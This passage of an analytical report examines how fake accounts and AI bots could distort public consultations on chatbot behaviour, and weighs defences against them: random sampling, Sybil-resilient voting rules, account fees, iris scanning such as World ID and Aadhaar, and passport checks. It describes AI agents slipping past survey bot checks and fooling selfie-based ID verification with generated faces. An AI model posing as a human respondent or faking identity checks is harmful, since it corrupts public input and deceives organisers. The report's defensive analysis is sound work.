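Participants can also interfere with the evidence, because their own browsers collect much of it. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, 13.7 per cent of that group's responses had no record of keystrokes, whereas every response in the other groups had one. Some people had probably altered or switched off the tracking script.

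Many real participants also let a chatbot write their answers. Xu and Malkin suspected this of 8 per cent of participants in the basic survey on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk, mostly because of how those participants copied and pasted text, but had no independent way to confirm it. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 11.1 per cent of the suspected AI users wanted it deleted, compared with 29.6 per cent of the other participants. If people did this in a consultation about a chatbot's behaviour, the company would be collecting a chatbot's answers instead of the participants' own views, even if every participant was human, unique and entitled to take part.

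Prolific checks participants' identities as well as their behaviour. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, lists "bank-grade ID verification" separately from its checks for bots. But Westwood points out that an identity check at the start of a survey can't guarantee that the same person completes it.

### How AI companies have recruited people

Several AI companies have relied on recruited participants for their larger studies of public opinion. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they used the survey company PureSpectrum to find a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They relied on PureSpectrum's demographic data, screened only for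 familiarity with generative AI, and describe no identity check of their own.

Participants cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. They had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Anthropic then trained a research model on the rules with the broadest support. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's existing rules, and the two performed about equally well in language and mathematics.

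OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec drew about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. The company's account does not name a recruiter or describe an identity check. The answers led to changes in the Model Spec, but only after an internal review that also considered risks the participants could not see.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later turned the same participants' answers into a public dataset of criteria for judging a model's replies, and it shows how much influence one person can have even in a sample of this size. About 17 people, on average, contributed to the criteria for each prompt. They could write their own criteria and rate them from −10 to 10, and no other participant rated those. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, favouring those with the highest average ratings. A fake participant could therefore write a criterion,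 rate it 10 and give it the highest possible average. The process also merges similar criteria and includes human review, which might remove a bad one.

Anthropic Public Record is by far the largest of the three exercises, with 51,993 respondents aged 16 or over (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov recruited them from its online panel in November and December 2025, with quotas in each state for age, gender, education and ethnicity, and the results were weighted to match the population. The published method does not mention an identity check. Anthropic is treating the survey as a baseline for tracking public attitudes and doesn't report any change to a model or its rules.

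Quotas and weights correct for having too many graduates or too few young men, but they work only if respondents describe themselves honestly. Westwood's bot takes its personas from census estimates, so its fakes would fit the quotas very well. The survey's margin of error, ±0.6 percentage points, covers only random sampling error, not fakes. If about 620 of the 51,993 respondents were fakes who all gave the same answer, they would also move a result of 50 per cent by 0.6 points.

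### Drawing names from a bad list

Random sampling does not keep fakes out, because a sample will tend to contain the same share of them as the list it is drawn from. Suppose a company has 100,000 registered accounts, 20,000 of them fake, and invites 1,000 at random. It should expect to invite 200 fakes, and in about 95 draws out of 100 the number will be between 175 and 225. If everyone replies, the Sybil share of the sample will be about 20 per cent. A larger sample would usually be even closer to 20 per cent.

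Fake accounts can reverse the result. If they make up 20 per cent of a sample and all support a proposal that real users oppose by 55 per cent to 45, support in the sample will be about 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 100 = 56 per cent.

Random selection does remove one of the attacker's advantages. In an open vote, all the attacker's accounts vote, while most real users don't. The 500 accounts in the opening example made up 5 per cent of the vote. If that company had a million registered accounts, the same 500 would be 0.05 per cent of the list, and a random sample of 1,000 would probably include at most one of them. The attacker would need many more accounts to be sure of having any influence. To get 52 fakes into a poll of 1,600 people drawn from a panel of 100,000, the attacker would need about 3,250 accounts on the panel.

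Fake accounts regain some of their advantage if real people ignore their invitations. Suppose 2 per cent of the accounts on a list are fake. If all the fakes reply but only a tenth of the real people do, fakes will make up 17 per cent of the replies. A low response rate should therefore worry organisers even when the final sample is large.

### Better lists, and people who want to volunteer

Sampling protects a survey only if attackers find it hard to get onto the list from which the sample is drawn. Email lists are vulnerable because a new address takes a minute to create. In address-based sampling, the organiser picks postal addresses at random and writes to the people who live there. An attacker can't easily predict which addresses the organiser will choose, or add new ones, since a new postal address normally requires a building. Westwood recommends this method, among others, for research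 that needs a high level of assurance.

An address identifies a household, so the organiser still needs a rule for choosing one person in it. Some countries keep a population register, which avoids this problem because it should list each resident once. The registry then acts as the authority on identity that Douceur thought such systems needed, and any mistakes in its records carry over to the survey. These lists can miss people without a fixed home or official papers. Each also covers only one country, which is awkward for a company with users all over the world. An attacker can no longer get more invitations by opening more accounts, but the person who receives the letter may still let a bot write the answers.

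The main drawback of random sampling is that people can't volunteer. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a condition that affects one adult in 5,000, a random sample of 1,000 adults has only an 18 per cent chance of including anyone who has it. Someone who has noticed the problem can't report it unless she is selected. A sample of 1,000 may be enough to measure opinion, but it gives most people little say, because on a service with a billion users, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being asked.

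An open feedback form lets these people in. Fake accounts do less harm there if staff investigate the replies as reports and arguments instead of counting them as votes. Sending an argument from 500 accounts doesn't make it stronger, but staff still need time to read 500 AI-written versions of a bad one.

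## Which voting rules stay safe when some voters are fake?

If an organiser can't keep out every fake account, a different voting rule might make the fakes harmless. It would also avoid the need for an identity authority, which Douceur thought large systems required. Researchers have studied such rules for about twenty years, and the useful ones all favour either the status quo or people with money.

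### Rules that leave nothing to gain

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can get a better result by voting under extra names. Yokoo and colleagues introduced the idea in 2004, in work on auctions. Majority rule fails this test, because someone with a second account can turn a tie into a win.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every rule that is false-name-proof, treats all options alike and never leaves people worse off for voting. The best of these rules for two options is very crude, as Wagman and Conitzer (2008) explain in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*. If all the votes are for one option, that option wins. Otherwise the organiser tosses a coin, even if the vote was 100 to 1. With more options, the organiser draws two at random and applies the same rule to that pair.

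*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) gives a short proof of why such rules are so unresponsive. Suppose a newcomer has exactly the same preferences as Ana, who has already voted. The newcomer's vote can't improve the result for Ana, because then she could have gained by casting it herself under a false name, which the rule prevents. It can't make the result worse for the newcomer, because the rule never leaves people worse off for voting. Since the two want the same things, the result must stay the same.

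Repeating this step removes every duplicate vote. A false-name-proof rule must therefore handle the 4,900 to 4,600 vote in the opening example the same way as a vote of one to one. If the rule also treats both options alike, it must decide that vote by chance. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule can meet all these conditions without using chance.

The options are a little better when people vote on a list of separate items. Fioravanti and Massó showed in 2024 that some rules then work without randomness, but each item must pass either on a single vote or only if the vote is unanimous. A single vote may be enough for reports of dangerous answers, since a company might want to investigate each one anyway. Neither threshold would be much use for writing a chatbot's rules. The result also assumes that people's views on one item don't depend on what happens to the others, which isn't true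 of someone who wants a chatbot to give opinions only if it labels them as opinions.

### Using the status quo as a default

One way around these results is to treat the status quo differently from the other options. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that every vote should include the option of leaving things as they are. Otherwise, whoever sets the question can force a change by listing only new proposals. In their example, a vote on where to move a hospital should let people choose its present site.

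Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, use this option as a defence against fake voters. They accept that some fakes will get in, and set two requirements:

- Safety: fakes cannot force a change that most genuine voters oppose.
- Liveness: genuine voters can still make a change, even if every fake opposes it.

Safety alone is easy, since a rule that never changes anything is perfectly safe. The difficulty is in meeting both requirements.

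Suppose a fraction *s* of the votes are fake. The worst case for safety is that all the fakes vote for the change. To be sure that most genuine voters also want it, the organiser must require more than all the fake votes plus half the genuine ones:

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

This is a simple majority plus half the Sybil share. The worst case for liveness is that all the fakes vote against the change. Genuine voters then have only their own share, 1 − *s*, and even if they all agree they can pass the change only if

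1 − s > (1 + s)/2, which means s < 1/3.

If 200 of the 1,000 accounts in a vote are fake, *s* = 0.2 and a change needs more than 600 votes to pass. If all the fake accounts support the change, it still needs votes from at least 401 of the 800 genuine voters, a majority. If they all oppose it, it needs at least 601 genuine votes, or just over 75 per cent. The attacker therefore can't pass a change without the support of most genuine voters, but can block one that 70 per cent of them want.

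| Sybil share | Votes needed for a change | Genuine support needed if all fakes oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 52.5% | More than 55.3% |
| 10% | More than 55% | More than 61.1% |
| 20% | More than 60% | More than 75% |
| 30% | More than 65% | More than 92.9% |
| One third | More than 66.7% | Impossible |

When more than one third of voters are fake, the fakes can block any change but still can't force one. In the net neutrality proceeding, *s* was about 0.8, so a change would have needed support from more than 90 per cent of comments, but only about 20 per cent were genuine.

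How well the rule works in the opening example depends on what the chatbot already does. With *s* at about 5 per cent, a change needs 52.5 per cent of the vote, or 5,250 of the 10,000 votes. If the chatbot currently lays out the main positions, the attack fails because only 5,100 votes are for giving an opinion. If it currently gives its opinion, the 4,900 people who want it to stop lose, even though they are a majority of the genuine voters. They would have lost without the fakes too, because the higher threshold blocks narrow majorities and 4,900 is only 51.6 per cent of the 9,501 genuine votes.

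The same approach works with several proposals. The winner must beat the status quo and each remaining rival by the higher margin, or nothing changes. It also works for choosing a number. Suppose a company keeps deleted chats for 30 days, and five people propose 10, 40, 60, 90 and 365 days. The middle proposal is 60. If one in five voters may be fake, the organiser drops the highest proposal, in case a fake voter made it, and adds the current value to keep the count odd. The middle value is now 40 days, which the company adopts. Shahaf and colleagues prove that this procedure also satisfies both requirements while *s* is below one third, and that no safe rule could go further.

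### When real people don't vote

These calculations assume that all genuine people vote, which rarely happens. In a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, only 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible people took part (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, 2020).

They consider a register of accounts in which a fraction σ are fake and a fraction μ belong to real people who don't vote. In the worst case, the absent people all oppose a change that the fakes all support. To be safe, the organiser must then require votes from more than (1 + σ)/2 of the whole register, and not just of those voting. (Meir and colleagues do this by adding imaginary votes for the status quo.) The real people who do vote make up 1 − σ − μ of the register, so they can reach that threshold only if

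3σ + 2μ < 1.

No other rule can do better without further assumptions. Meir and colleagues say that the rule can cope with 20 per cent fakes and 20 per cent abstainers, but putting those figures into their condition gives exactly 1, which the condition excludes. Even with no fakes, the rule fails once half the people abstain. The Cambridge vote could not have come close to meeting the condition.

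The condition is easier to meet if the real people who vote are a random sample of all real people. It then becomes 3σ + μ < 1, meaning that fakes must cast less than a third of the votes.

Suppose a company has 10,000 registered accounts, 500 of them fake. All the fakes vote, but only 1,500 real people do, so the Sybil share of the vote is 25 per cent. If those 1,500 are typical of the other real people, a change needs more than 1,250 of the 2,000 votes. If the company can't assume that, a change needs more than 5,250 votes, so nothing can pass. The assumption seems doubtful for an open consultation, since people with strong feelings about chatbots are probably more likely to reply.

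Meir and colleagues also study proxy voting, where each absent person's vote goes to the active voter with the closest position. If the active voters are a random sample of the real people, the limit returns to one third of the whole register, even when very few people vote directly. But this assumes that every absent person delegates their vote to the closest match, which Meir and colleagues accept may be unrealistic.

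### Splitting a budget between accounts

Some voting systems are designed to measure how strongly people feel. In quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and casting *v* votes on a question uses *v*² credits. One vote uses one credit and ten votes use 100, so people can put more weight on the questions they care about, but each additional vote takes more credits than the last.

The rising price depends on each person having only one account. A budget of *B* credits buys √B votes from a single account. If the owner divides it equally between *k* accounts, each one buys √(B/k) votes, and the total is

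k × √(B/k) = √(kB).

With 100 credits, one account can cast 10 votes, but 100 accounts with one credit each can cast 100 between them. If the organiser gives every new account its own 100 credits, those 100 accounts can cast 1,000 votes in total.

A different formula doesn't solve the problem. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, studied all the usual concave rules, in which each extra credit adds less voting power than the one before. They assumed that each account costs a fixed fee to open and use. An attacker can work out which account size gives the most votes for the money, fee included, then open as many accounts of that size as the budget allows. Doubling the budget roughly doubles the number of accounts and therefore the votes, so large budgets no longer get fewer votes per dollar.

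Under quadratic voting, an attacker's best plan is to spend as much on votes in each fake account as the account's fee. Doubling the fee reduces the attacker's votes by only about 29 per cent, and they still grow in proportion to the money spent.

Bennett and colleagues estimated the effect using real votes from five decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote with cryptocurrency tokens. These were ENS, Compound, Uniswap, Arbitrum and ZKsync. They took the ten most recent completed proposals from each as of April 2026, recalculated the voting power under different rules, and worked out what an attacker would have to spend to match everyone who had voted.

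With one vote per token, matching the voters on an average Uniswap proposal would take about $303 million in tokens. Under quadratic voting, it would take about $75,000 split across many accounts, roughly 4,000 times less. The same $75,000 in a single account would provide 0.38 per cent of the votes needed. For the other four organisations, quadratic voting made the attack between 1,172 and 3,006 times cheaper. A rule with a steeper discount for large holders made it cheaper still, by a factor of more than 229,000 for Uniswap.

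These are calculations, not real attacks. They assume that nobody else splits their tokens and that a visible attack wouldn't bring out more honest voters. If everyone split their tokens, the system would return roughly to one vote per token. But people who follow the rules would be the last to split theirs, and until they did, they would have much less influence than the attacker.

A similar problem could affect AI feedback even if no credits or tokens are involved. Suppose a company gives less weight to each additional rating from the same account, so that a few heavy users don't dominate. This is sensible if each person has one account, but it also gives anyone with many ratings to submit a reason to spread them across several accounts.

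### Charging for extra accounts

If extra accounts cost something, an organiser can do better than toss a coin. Wagman and Conitzer assume that everyone's first vote is free and that each further vote costs *c*, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. They prove that the best false-name-proof rule for two options then gives the leading option this chance of winning:

½ + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

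A unanimous vote still wins outright. If *c* is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, a lead of three gives 95 per cent, and a lead of four makes the win certain. An extra vote costs 0.15 and raises the chance of winning by at most 0.15, so nobody gains by buying one. In a large electorate, the lead is usually big enough to make the win certain, so this rule nearly always picks the same winner as an honest majority vote.

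However, *c* is very small when someone has a lot at stake. If an account costs $1 and the result is worth $1 million to a company, *c* is one in a million. To remove that company's incentive to cheat, the organiser would have to give an option leading by 300 votes only a 50.03 per cent chance of winning, which is hardly better than the coin toss. Wagman and Conitzer's example of a cost was the effort of solving a CAPTCHA to open an email account, and AI agents have since greatly reduced that effort.

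Groups are also a problem, because several people gain from the same extra vote. Suppose the vote is tied at two votes each and *c* is 0.15. If the two supporters of one option each cast an extra vote, its chance of winning rises by 0.30, while each supporter loses only 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also resists such groups, but it is much less useful. When *c* is 0.1 and neither option has more than two thirds of the support, the rule picks the less popular option at least 40 per cent of the time in very large electorates.

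A fee for each account can look high enough to deter fake accounts and still be too low. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives the example of a prize worth 10 that participants share in proportion to how many accounts they have. Each account costs 0.1, and other people hold three accounts in total. Someone with one account makes 2.4 after costs, and someone with two makes 3.8. By the same formula, profit is highest with 14 accounts.

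*An Efficient and Sybil Attack Resistant Voting Mechanism* (Lenzi, 2024) proposes deposits instead of fees. People deposit money to show how strongly they support each option, and later get some or all of it back under a formula designed to make extra accounts unprofitable. The proof assumes that voters don't form coalitions, are indifferent to risk and hold beliefs of a particular mathematical form. The formula also divides the benefit of voting by 1.5 for each additional participant. Even with 50 participants, people would have almost no reason to vote carefully, so the method looks unsuitable for a mass consultation.

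All these methods favour people with money. A $5 charge per account might stop a student from opening even one, while a company could open 500 for $2,500. Refundable deposits don't help much, because a rich attacker gets the money back. An organiser could charge much more for a person's tenth account than for the first, but only if the organiser knows that all ten belong to the same person. Bennett and colleagues point out that this requires the identity check the fee was supposed to replace.

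### What the organiser needs to know

The rules based on the status quo don't charge anyone, but the organiser has to know *s*, the share of accounts that are fake. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of accounts, for example by looking at their owners' Facebook profiles, and adding a margin for error. If 30 of 300 sampled accounts were fake, a cautious organiser might assume *s* is 0.14 and require 57 per cent of the vote to change the status quo.

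This works only if the people checking can recognise a fake. The estimates of the share of AI agents in online surveys ran from under 1 per cent to 41 per cent. At 1 per cent, a change would need 50.5 per cent of the vote. At 41 per cent, it would need 70.5 per cent, and the fakes could block any change by voting against it. Meir and colleagues note that overestimating the share is still safe, although it makes change harder. Underestimating it leaves the vote open to attack, and an attacker who learns the threshold can add accounts until it no longer protects anyone.

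Many decisions about AI also have no obvious status quo. A consultation on an existing document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, has one, because the company can keep the current wording unless enough people want to change it. But the company wrote that wording, so the voting rule protects its first choice from real critics as well as fake ones. On a new question, Shapiro and Talmon would treat having no rule as the status quo. But a chatbot still has to respond when a user raises the question, so having no rule leaves the decision to its training.

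Ratings used for preference tuning often compare two new answers, neither of which is the default. A new model on a leaderboard has no earlier score to fall back on. Shahaf and colleagues say they have no answer for the similar problem of setting a number for the first time, because even one fake voter can shift the median vote and nobody can tell in which direction.

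## Can biometrics or official documents show that each participant is a different person?

Voting rules that favour the status quo work only while fewer than a third of the votes are fake, and charging more for each extra account works only if the organiser knows who owns each account. Both conditions would be easier to meet if people had to enrol with something they have only one of, such as their body. Official documents are less suitable because many people own several.

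### One comparison or a million

A border gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in one passport. A match is good evidence that the passport is hers, but it doesn't show whether she came through yesterday with a different one. To find that out, the software would have to compare her face with those of everyone who had used the gate before.

This search gets harder as more people enrol. Let *f* be the false match rate, the chance that the software mistakes one person for another in a single comparison. If *N* people have enrolled and the comparisons are independent, a new and honest applicant has a (1 − f)ᴺ chance of matching none of them. The chance that the system wrongly refuses her is therefore

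1 − (1 − f)ᴺ,

which is about *Nf* when that number is small.

Suppose *f* is one in a billion, which would be a very good error rate for unlocking a phone. With a million people enrolled, the system wrongly refuses one honest applicant in 1,000. With 18 million, it refuses 1.8 per cent of honest applicants, and by then it has turned away about 160,000 of them. With a billion, it refuses 63 per cent, which would make it useless at that size.

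In *Searching for doppelgängers*, Daugman and Downing (2015) describe a "biometric birthday problem". At a false match rate of one in 1,000, which they call usual for face recognition, a group of 38 people is more likely than not to include two whom the software confuses. Face recognition has improved since then. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now tests it on as many as 12 million identities, according to a vendor's article on asmag, a security trade site.

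The software can also make the opposite mistake, a false non-match, when it fails to recognise someone who has already enrolled and gives them a second account. The chance of this doesn't grow with *N*, because only the person's own earlier record could reveal that they had enrolled before. If the operator requires a closer resemblance before declaring a match, the system refuses fewer honest people but lets more repeat applicants through.

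### Why the iris suits a large search

World ID, the best-known attempt to give everyone in the world a single credential, relies on the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter from the project's white paper, explains how software can turn a picture of the iris into a string of ones and zeros called an iris code. The software uses small wave-shaped filters to measure the pattern of light and dark at many points. At each point, it records only which quarter of the wave's cycle fits best, so the code changes little if the picture is dim or slightly blurred.

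The software compares two codes by calculating the share of bits that differ. Codes from different eyes, even those of identical twins, are as unrelated as two series of coin tosses, so about half their bits differ. Because people tilt their heads, the software tries several rotations and keeps the closest match, which lowers the usual figure for different eyes to about 45 per cent. For two pictures of the same eye, the average is usually below 15 per cent. Daugman and Downing made 100 billion comparisons between different eyes, using codes from border checks in the United Arab Emirates, and 99 per cent of the results fell between 40 and 50 per cent.

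This wide gap makes very low false match rates possible. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (Daugman, 2005) put the rate below one in 200 billion with reasonable settings. But the Emirati database held only one code for each eye, so the study couldn't measure how often the software would fail to recognize a returning person.

### How World ID enrols a person

Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded World, formerly called Worldcoin, and Tools for Humanity is its main developer. An applicant goes to an Orb, a scanner about the size of a football. According to Biometric Update's *World ID changing the world or sci fi dystopia*, its cameras photograph the eyes from several angles and in several kinds of light, partly to detect fakes. A secure chip in the Orb then signs the resulting iris codes to show that they came from a genuine device.

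The Orb encrypts the data, sends it to the applicant's phone and deletes its own copy, according to a company statement in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. The pictures stay on the phone, but the iris code goes in encrypted pieces to several outside organisations, including universities. No single piece reveals the code. For instance, to store the number 7, one computer might hold 52 and another −45. Neither number reveals the 7 on its own, but the computers can still use them together in calculations.

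The organisations' computers jointly compare the new code with everyone else's. They reveal only whether there is a match, as Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* explains. If there is no match, the applicant gets a verified World ID. World says the system makes 50 million comparisons a second. At that speed, checking one applicant against 18 million people should take less than half a second, and checking against a billion should take about 20 seconds.

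The Worldcoin Foundation announced in May 2024 that it had moved the codes to a system of this general kind and deleted the old one. The new system still needs a lasting record of everyone's irises to compare with each new applicant's. No single organisation is supposed to hold readable codes, which partly supports Jeff John Roberts's statement in the Fortune newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026) that the technology does not create a central database of individuals. But if enough of the organisations pooled their pieces, they could reconstruct the record.

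### World's error rates

The white paper considers three pairs of error rates for a single eye: one from Daugman's research, one from the Japanese company NEC's results in NIST tests, and the project's own early, cautious guess about scanning people outdoors. The designers also had to choose whether to refuse an applicant when one eye matches or only when both do. The table shows the consequences for a system with 18 million people, assuming errors in the two eyes are independent.

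| Rates for one eye (false match; false non-match) | Honest applicants refused if one matching eye is enough | Honest applicants refused if both eyes must match | Repeat applicants accepted if both eyes must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman (1.1 in 10 million; 0.014%) | 98% | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.03% |
| NEC (1 in 100 million; 4.5%) | 30% | 1 in 560 million | 8.8% |
| Cautious guess (1 in a million; 0.5%) | Nearly all | 1 in 56,000 | 1% |

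The white paper concludes that the system should reject an applicant as a duplicate only if both eyes match, because otherwise it would break down after a few million people. This rule protects honest applicants but makes cheating easier, since a cheat needs to disguise only one eye. At NEC's error rates, roughly one in eleven repeat attempts would succeed.

The white paper reports Tools for Humanity's own assessment that its software performed much like the first row in uncontrolled conditions. NIST's *IREX 10*, an independent test that companies can enter, searches a database of 500,000 people and measures how many enrolled people the software misses when 1 per cent of strangers wrongly match someone. Biometric Update's *NEC claims win in NIST iris biometrics accuracy test* reports that NEC led in 2021 with a hit rate of 99.59 per cent. With the same settings, about 30 per cent of strangers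 would wrongly match someone in a database of 18 million. A larger system therefore has to be stricter about what counts as a match, and would then miss more duplicates.

NIST also found that using both eyes improves accuracy only moderately, because a blink or a sideways glance spoils both pictures at once. Most of the errors came from pictures like these, and someone who wants a second account can blink or look away on purpose. Forrester mentions evidence that alcohol may stop a scanner recognising people, because it dilates the pupils. This would help someone trying to enrol twice. The Orb can require another picture when the first is poor, and how strictly it does so probably matters as much as the published error rates.

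### How many people have enrolled, and what for

The World Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the project, reported in July 2026 that, by its own count, it had verified more than 18 million people, who had used their credentials more than 475 million times, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026).

In April 2025, World reported 26.1 million World IDs, but an Orb had checked only 12.35 million of the holders, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. World also offers weaker checks based on a selfie or a government document, and each business chooses which to accept, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the app was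 available in more than 150 countries by October 2026, but that "Proof of Human" still required a visit to an Orb. If a feedback site says only that it accepts World ID, readers therefore learn little about how well it prevents duplicate participants, because they don't know which check it requires.

In late 2026, businesses mainly use World's technology to combat fraud. Zoom shows a badge beside callers who have passed World's checks. The investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck are adopting the technology, and financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. Earlier in the year, DocuSign was testing it for electronic signatures and Tinder was extending a trial from Japan to the United States. World also has tools for approving the actions of AI agents.

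Most of these businesses want to know whether a particular caller or signatory is real, and don't much mind if someone has two accounts. Heavy use on video calls therefore provides little evidence about how well the uniqueness check resists someone determined to cheat. Concert ticket sales, for which World has built another tool, are closer to a public vote, because the seller wants to stop one buyer from posing as 500.

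### India's experience with a billion people

Aadhaar, India's national identity number, is a much larger test of the same idea. It uses fingerprints as well as irises, and the government had issued more than 1.29 billion numbers by March 2021. UIDAI (2012), the authority that runs it, measured both kinds of error when 84 million people had enrolled, and reported that the system caught 99.965 per cent of duplicates. Nadhamuni, then UIDAI's head of technology, wrote in slides that the duplicates in the test seemed to have better pictures than the population as a whole, so the true figure may have been lower.

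The system also wrongly matched 0.057 per cent of new applicants with someone else. Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* reported that, at a million enrolments a day, this meant staff had to review about 570 cases by hand. The share of matches that were wrong can't be worked out from this rate alone, because it also depends on how many people were trying to enrol twice. The newspaper's conclusion that over 99.9 per cent of the duplicates the system reported were real therefore doesn't follow.

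Mathews, in *Biometric identification*, used the measured rate to work out what would happen as the database grew. Of the matches among the first 100 million people, about 6 per cent would be mistakes. Among the last 100 million of 1.2 billion, about 61 per cent would be, because each new person would have so many more strangers to resemble. The total could reach 4.9 million mistaken matches. (Mathews also says that errors in the field were nearly six times higher than the scanners' specifications implied. But the specifications quoted imply an error rate 100 times higher than the one Mathews compares with, so this claim looks wrong.)

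The Indian authority could send doubtful cases to staff, who compared the records. Manual review would be harder for World, which says that neither it nor Tools for Humanity ever has access to the pictures of people's eyes. If its system wrongly matches an honest applicant with a stranger, nobody at the company can compare the pictures and correct the mistake.

India's later problems came only partly from the matching software. Its state auditor, the CAG, found that the authority had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by November 2019. That is under 0.04 per cent of the total, but it includes only the duplicates the authority discovered. Some residents had received numbers based on the same biometric data as other people, which the auditor blamed on poor biometrics and faulty documents as well as flaws in the search for duplicates. Children under five received numbers based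 on their parents' biometrics, with no check that the child didn't already have one.

Staff also manually processed the 0.14 per cent of people whom the biometric system could not identify, which would be about 1.8 million of the 1.29 billion. An organiser must either exclude such people or let them enrol another way. Attackers could use that second route too, and it may be easier than fooling the scanner.

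### Selfies and identity cards

Most companies that check documents online ask the customer to photograph an identity card and take a selfie or a short video. Software checks whether the card looks genuine, whether the two faces match and whether a live person is in front of the camera. A pass shows that someone who resembles the photograph probably has a genuine card. The software compares the customer's face only with the photograph on the card, so the comparison is just as accurate with a billion users.

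Matching a selfie to a document also doesn't detect duplicates. A woman with a passport, a driving licence and an identity card could pass three times. The service could reject a repeated name and birth date, but it would then turn away some people who share both, and it might still miss a dual national whose two countries spell her name differently. Comparing each selfie with all the earlier ones would have the same problem as a large iris search, where the chance of a false match grows with the number of comparisons.

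AI-made images are a serious problem for this method because the service receives only images. An attacker can generate a card for someone who does not exist, along with a matching face that turns and blinks on request. The attacker can then use software that imitates the phone's camera to send the images straight to the app, leaving no printed card or mask to detect.

Suppose a service catches 98 per cent of such attempts and each costs the attacker 50 cents. The attacker would need about 25,000 attempts, costing $12,500, to obtain 500 accounts, though the service might notice the failures. By the rule of three, a supplier would have to block about 3,000 test attacks in a row to show that fewer than one fake in 1,000 gets through. That result would apply only to the image generators used in the test.

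### Passport chips

Most modern passports contain a chip that a phone can read. It holds the owner's name, birth date, nationality and photograph, and a digital signature from the country that issued it. If anyone changes any of this data, the signature is no longer valid. An AI-generated picture of a passport fails this check because it has no chip, and a forger who made a chip wouldn't have the government's key to sign its data.

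Someone who has read the data from a real passport may still be able to copy it, signature included, onto another chip. Many passports prevent this with a secret key that never leaves the original chip, but the service has to check for that key. The service must also confirm that the person holding the passport is its owner. It usually does this with a selfie, which an attacker with a stolen passport could fake by using AI to imitate the owner's face. Even so, each fake account requires a real passport, and getting 500 real passports is much harder than generating 500 pictures.

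A passport chip is good evidence that a government recognises someone, but weaker evidence that they haven't already signed up to the service. Dual nationals can have passports from two countries, with no common identifier linking them, and some countries give frequent travellers a second passport. A renewed passport usually has a new number, so a service that stores only passport numbers would treat its owner as a new person.

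### National identity numbers

A national identity number deals with most of these problems within one country, because it normally stays the same when someone renews a card or moves house. But an attacker could copy the number from a form or a leaked database, so the service also needs the state, or a card with a secure chip, to confirm that the number's owner is the person taking part. AI-made images remain a threat if that confirmation relies on a selfie, but they matter little if it relies on the card's chip and a PIN.

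National ID numbers don't prevent duplicates between countries. India's Aadhaar number is for residents, so a foreigner who has lived in India for 182 days can have one as well as an ID number from their home country. Since 2019, Indians living abroad with a valid Indian passport can also get an Aadhaar number. A company running a worldwide vote could count each of these people twice, even if both countries' registers were perfect.

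An Aadhaar number also doesn't always show that its holder is entitled to vote. India's auditor found that the Aadhaar authority accepted applicants' own word that they met the residence rule. A company that used Aadhaar to consult people living in India would therefore be relying on unverified claims of residence.

### Inclusion, equality and security

Iris scanning is in principle very inclusive, because it works for people who have no papers. Aadhaar was created partly for this reason, since many Indians had no valid identity document and struggled to get welfare. World's Orb is much less inclusive in practice. Only about 1.1 million of its users were in North America in early 2026, according to figures cited by Axios. If a chatbot with a billion users required the Orb check for a vote, at most 1.8 per cent of them could take part without first finding an Orb. Some people with eye disorders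 might be unable to complete the scan even if they found one. Far more people already have official documents, but requiring them excludes people who never had any, and the passport check also requires a suitable phone.

Iris scans treat people more equally than documents do, because nobody can buy a second pair of irises. Documents give extra votes to people with several nationalities, who are often richer or more mobile than average. But these people usually get only two or three votes each, and an attacker would need 167 people with three documents apiece to match the 500 accounts in the opening example. This flaw may be acceptable in a consultation where the margin is large.

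An organiser might accept either an Orb check or a passport so that more people can take part. Anyone who has both could then vote twice, because World's record contains no name or passport number to compare. Requiring both would prevent this but exclude anyone who doesn't have both.

Security depends mainly on whether an attacker can easily repeat a trick. A photo of an ID card is the weakest option, because software can generate thousands of fakes. A passport chip is much stronger, unless a government with a valid signing key invents citizens. World's Orb requires a visit for each attempt, which slows cheating, but its uniqueness check can't detect a fabricated iris code. A random string of ones and zeros would differ from every stored code by about half, as a real stranger's code does, so it would almost certainly pass the check. The Orb relies on its cameras and signing chip to keep fabricated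 codes out. Someone who extracted the key from one device could enrol invented people until World noticed and stopped trusting that device.

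## Can people vouch for one another, and how much should that trust count?

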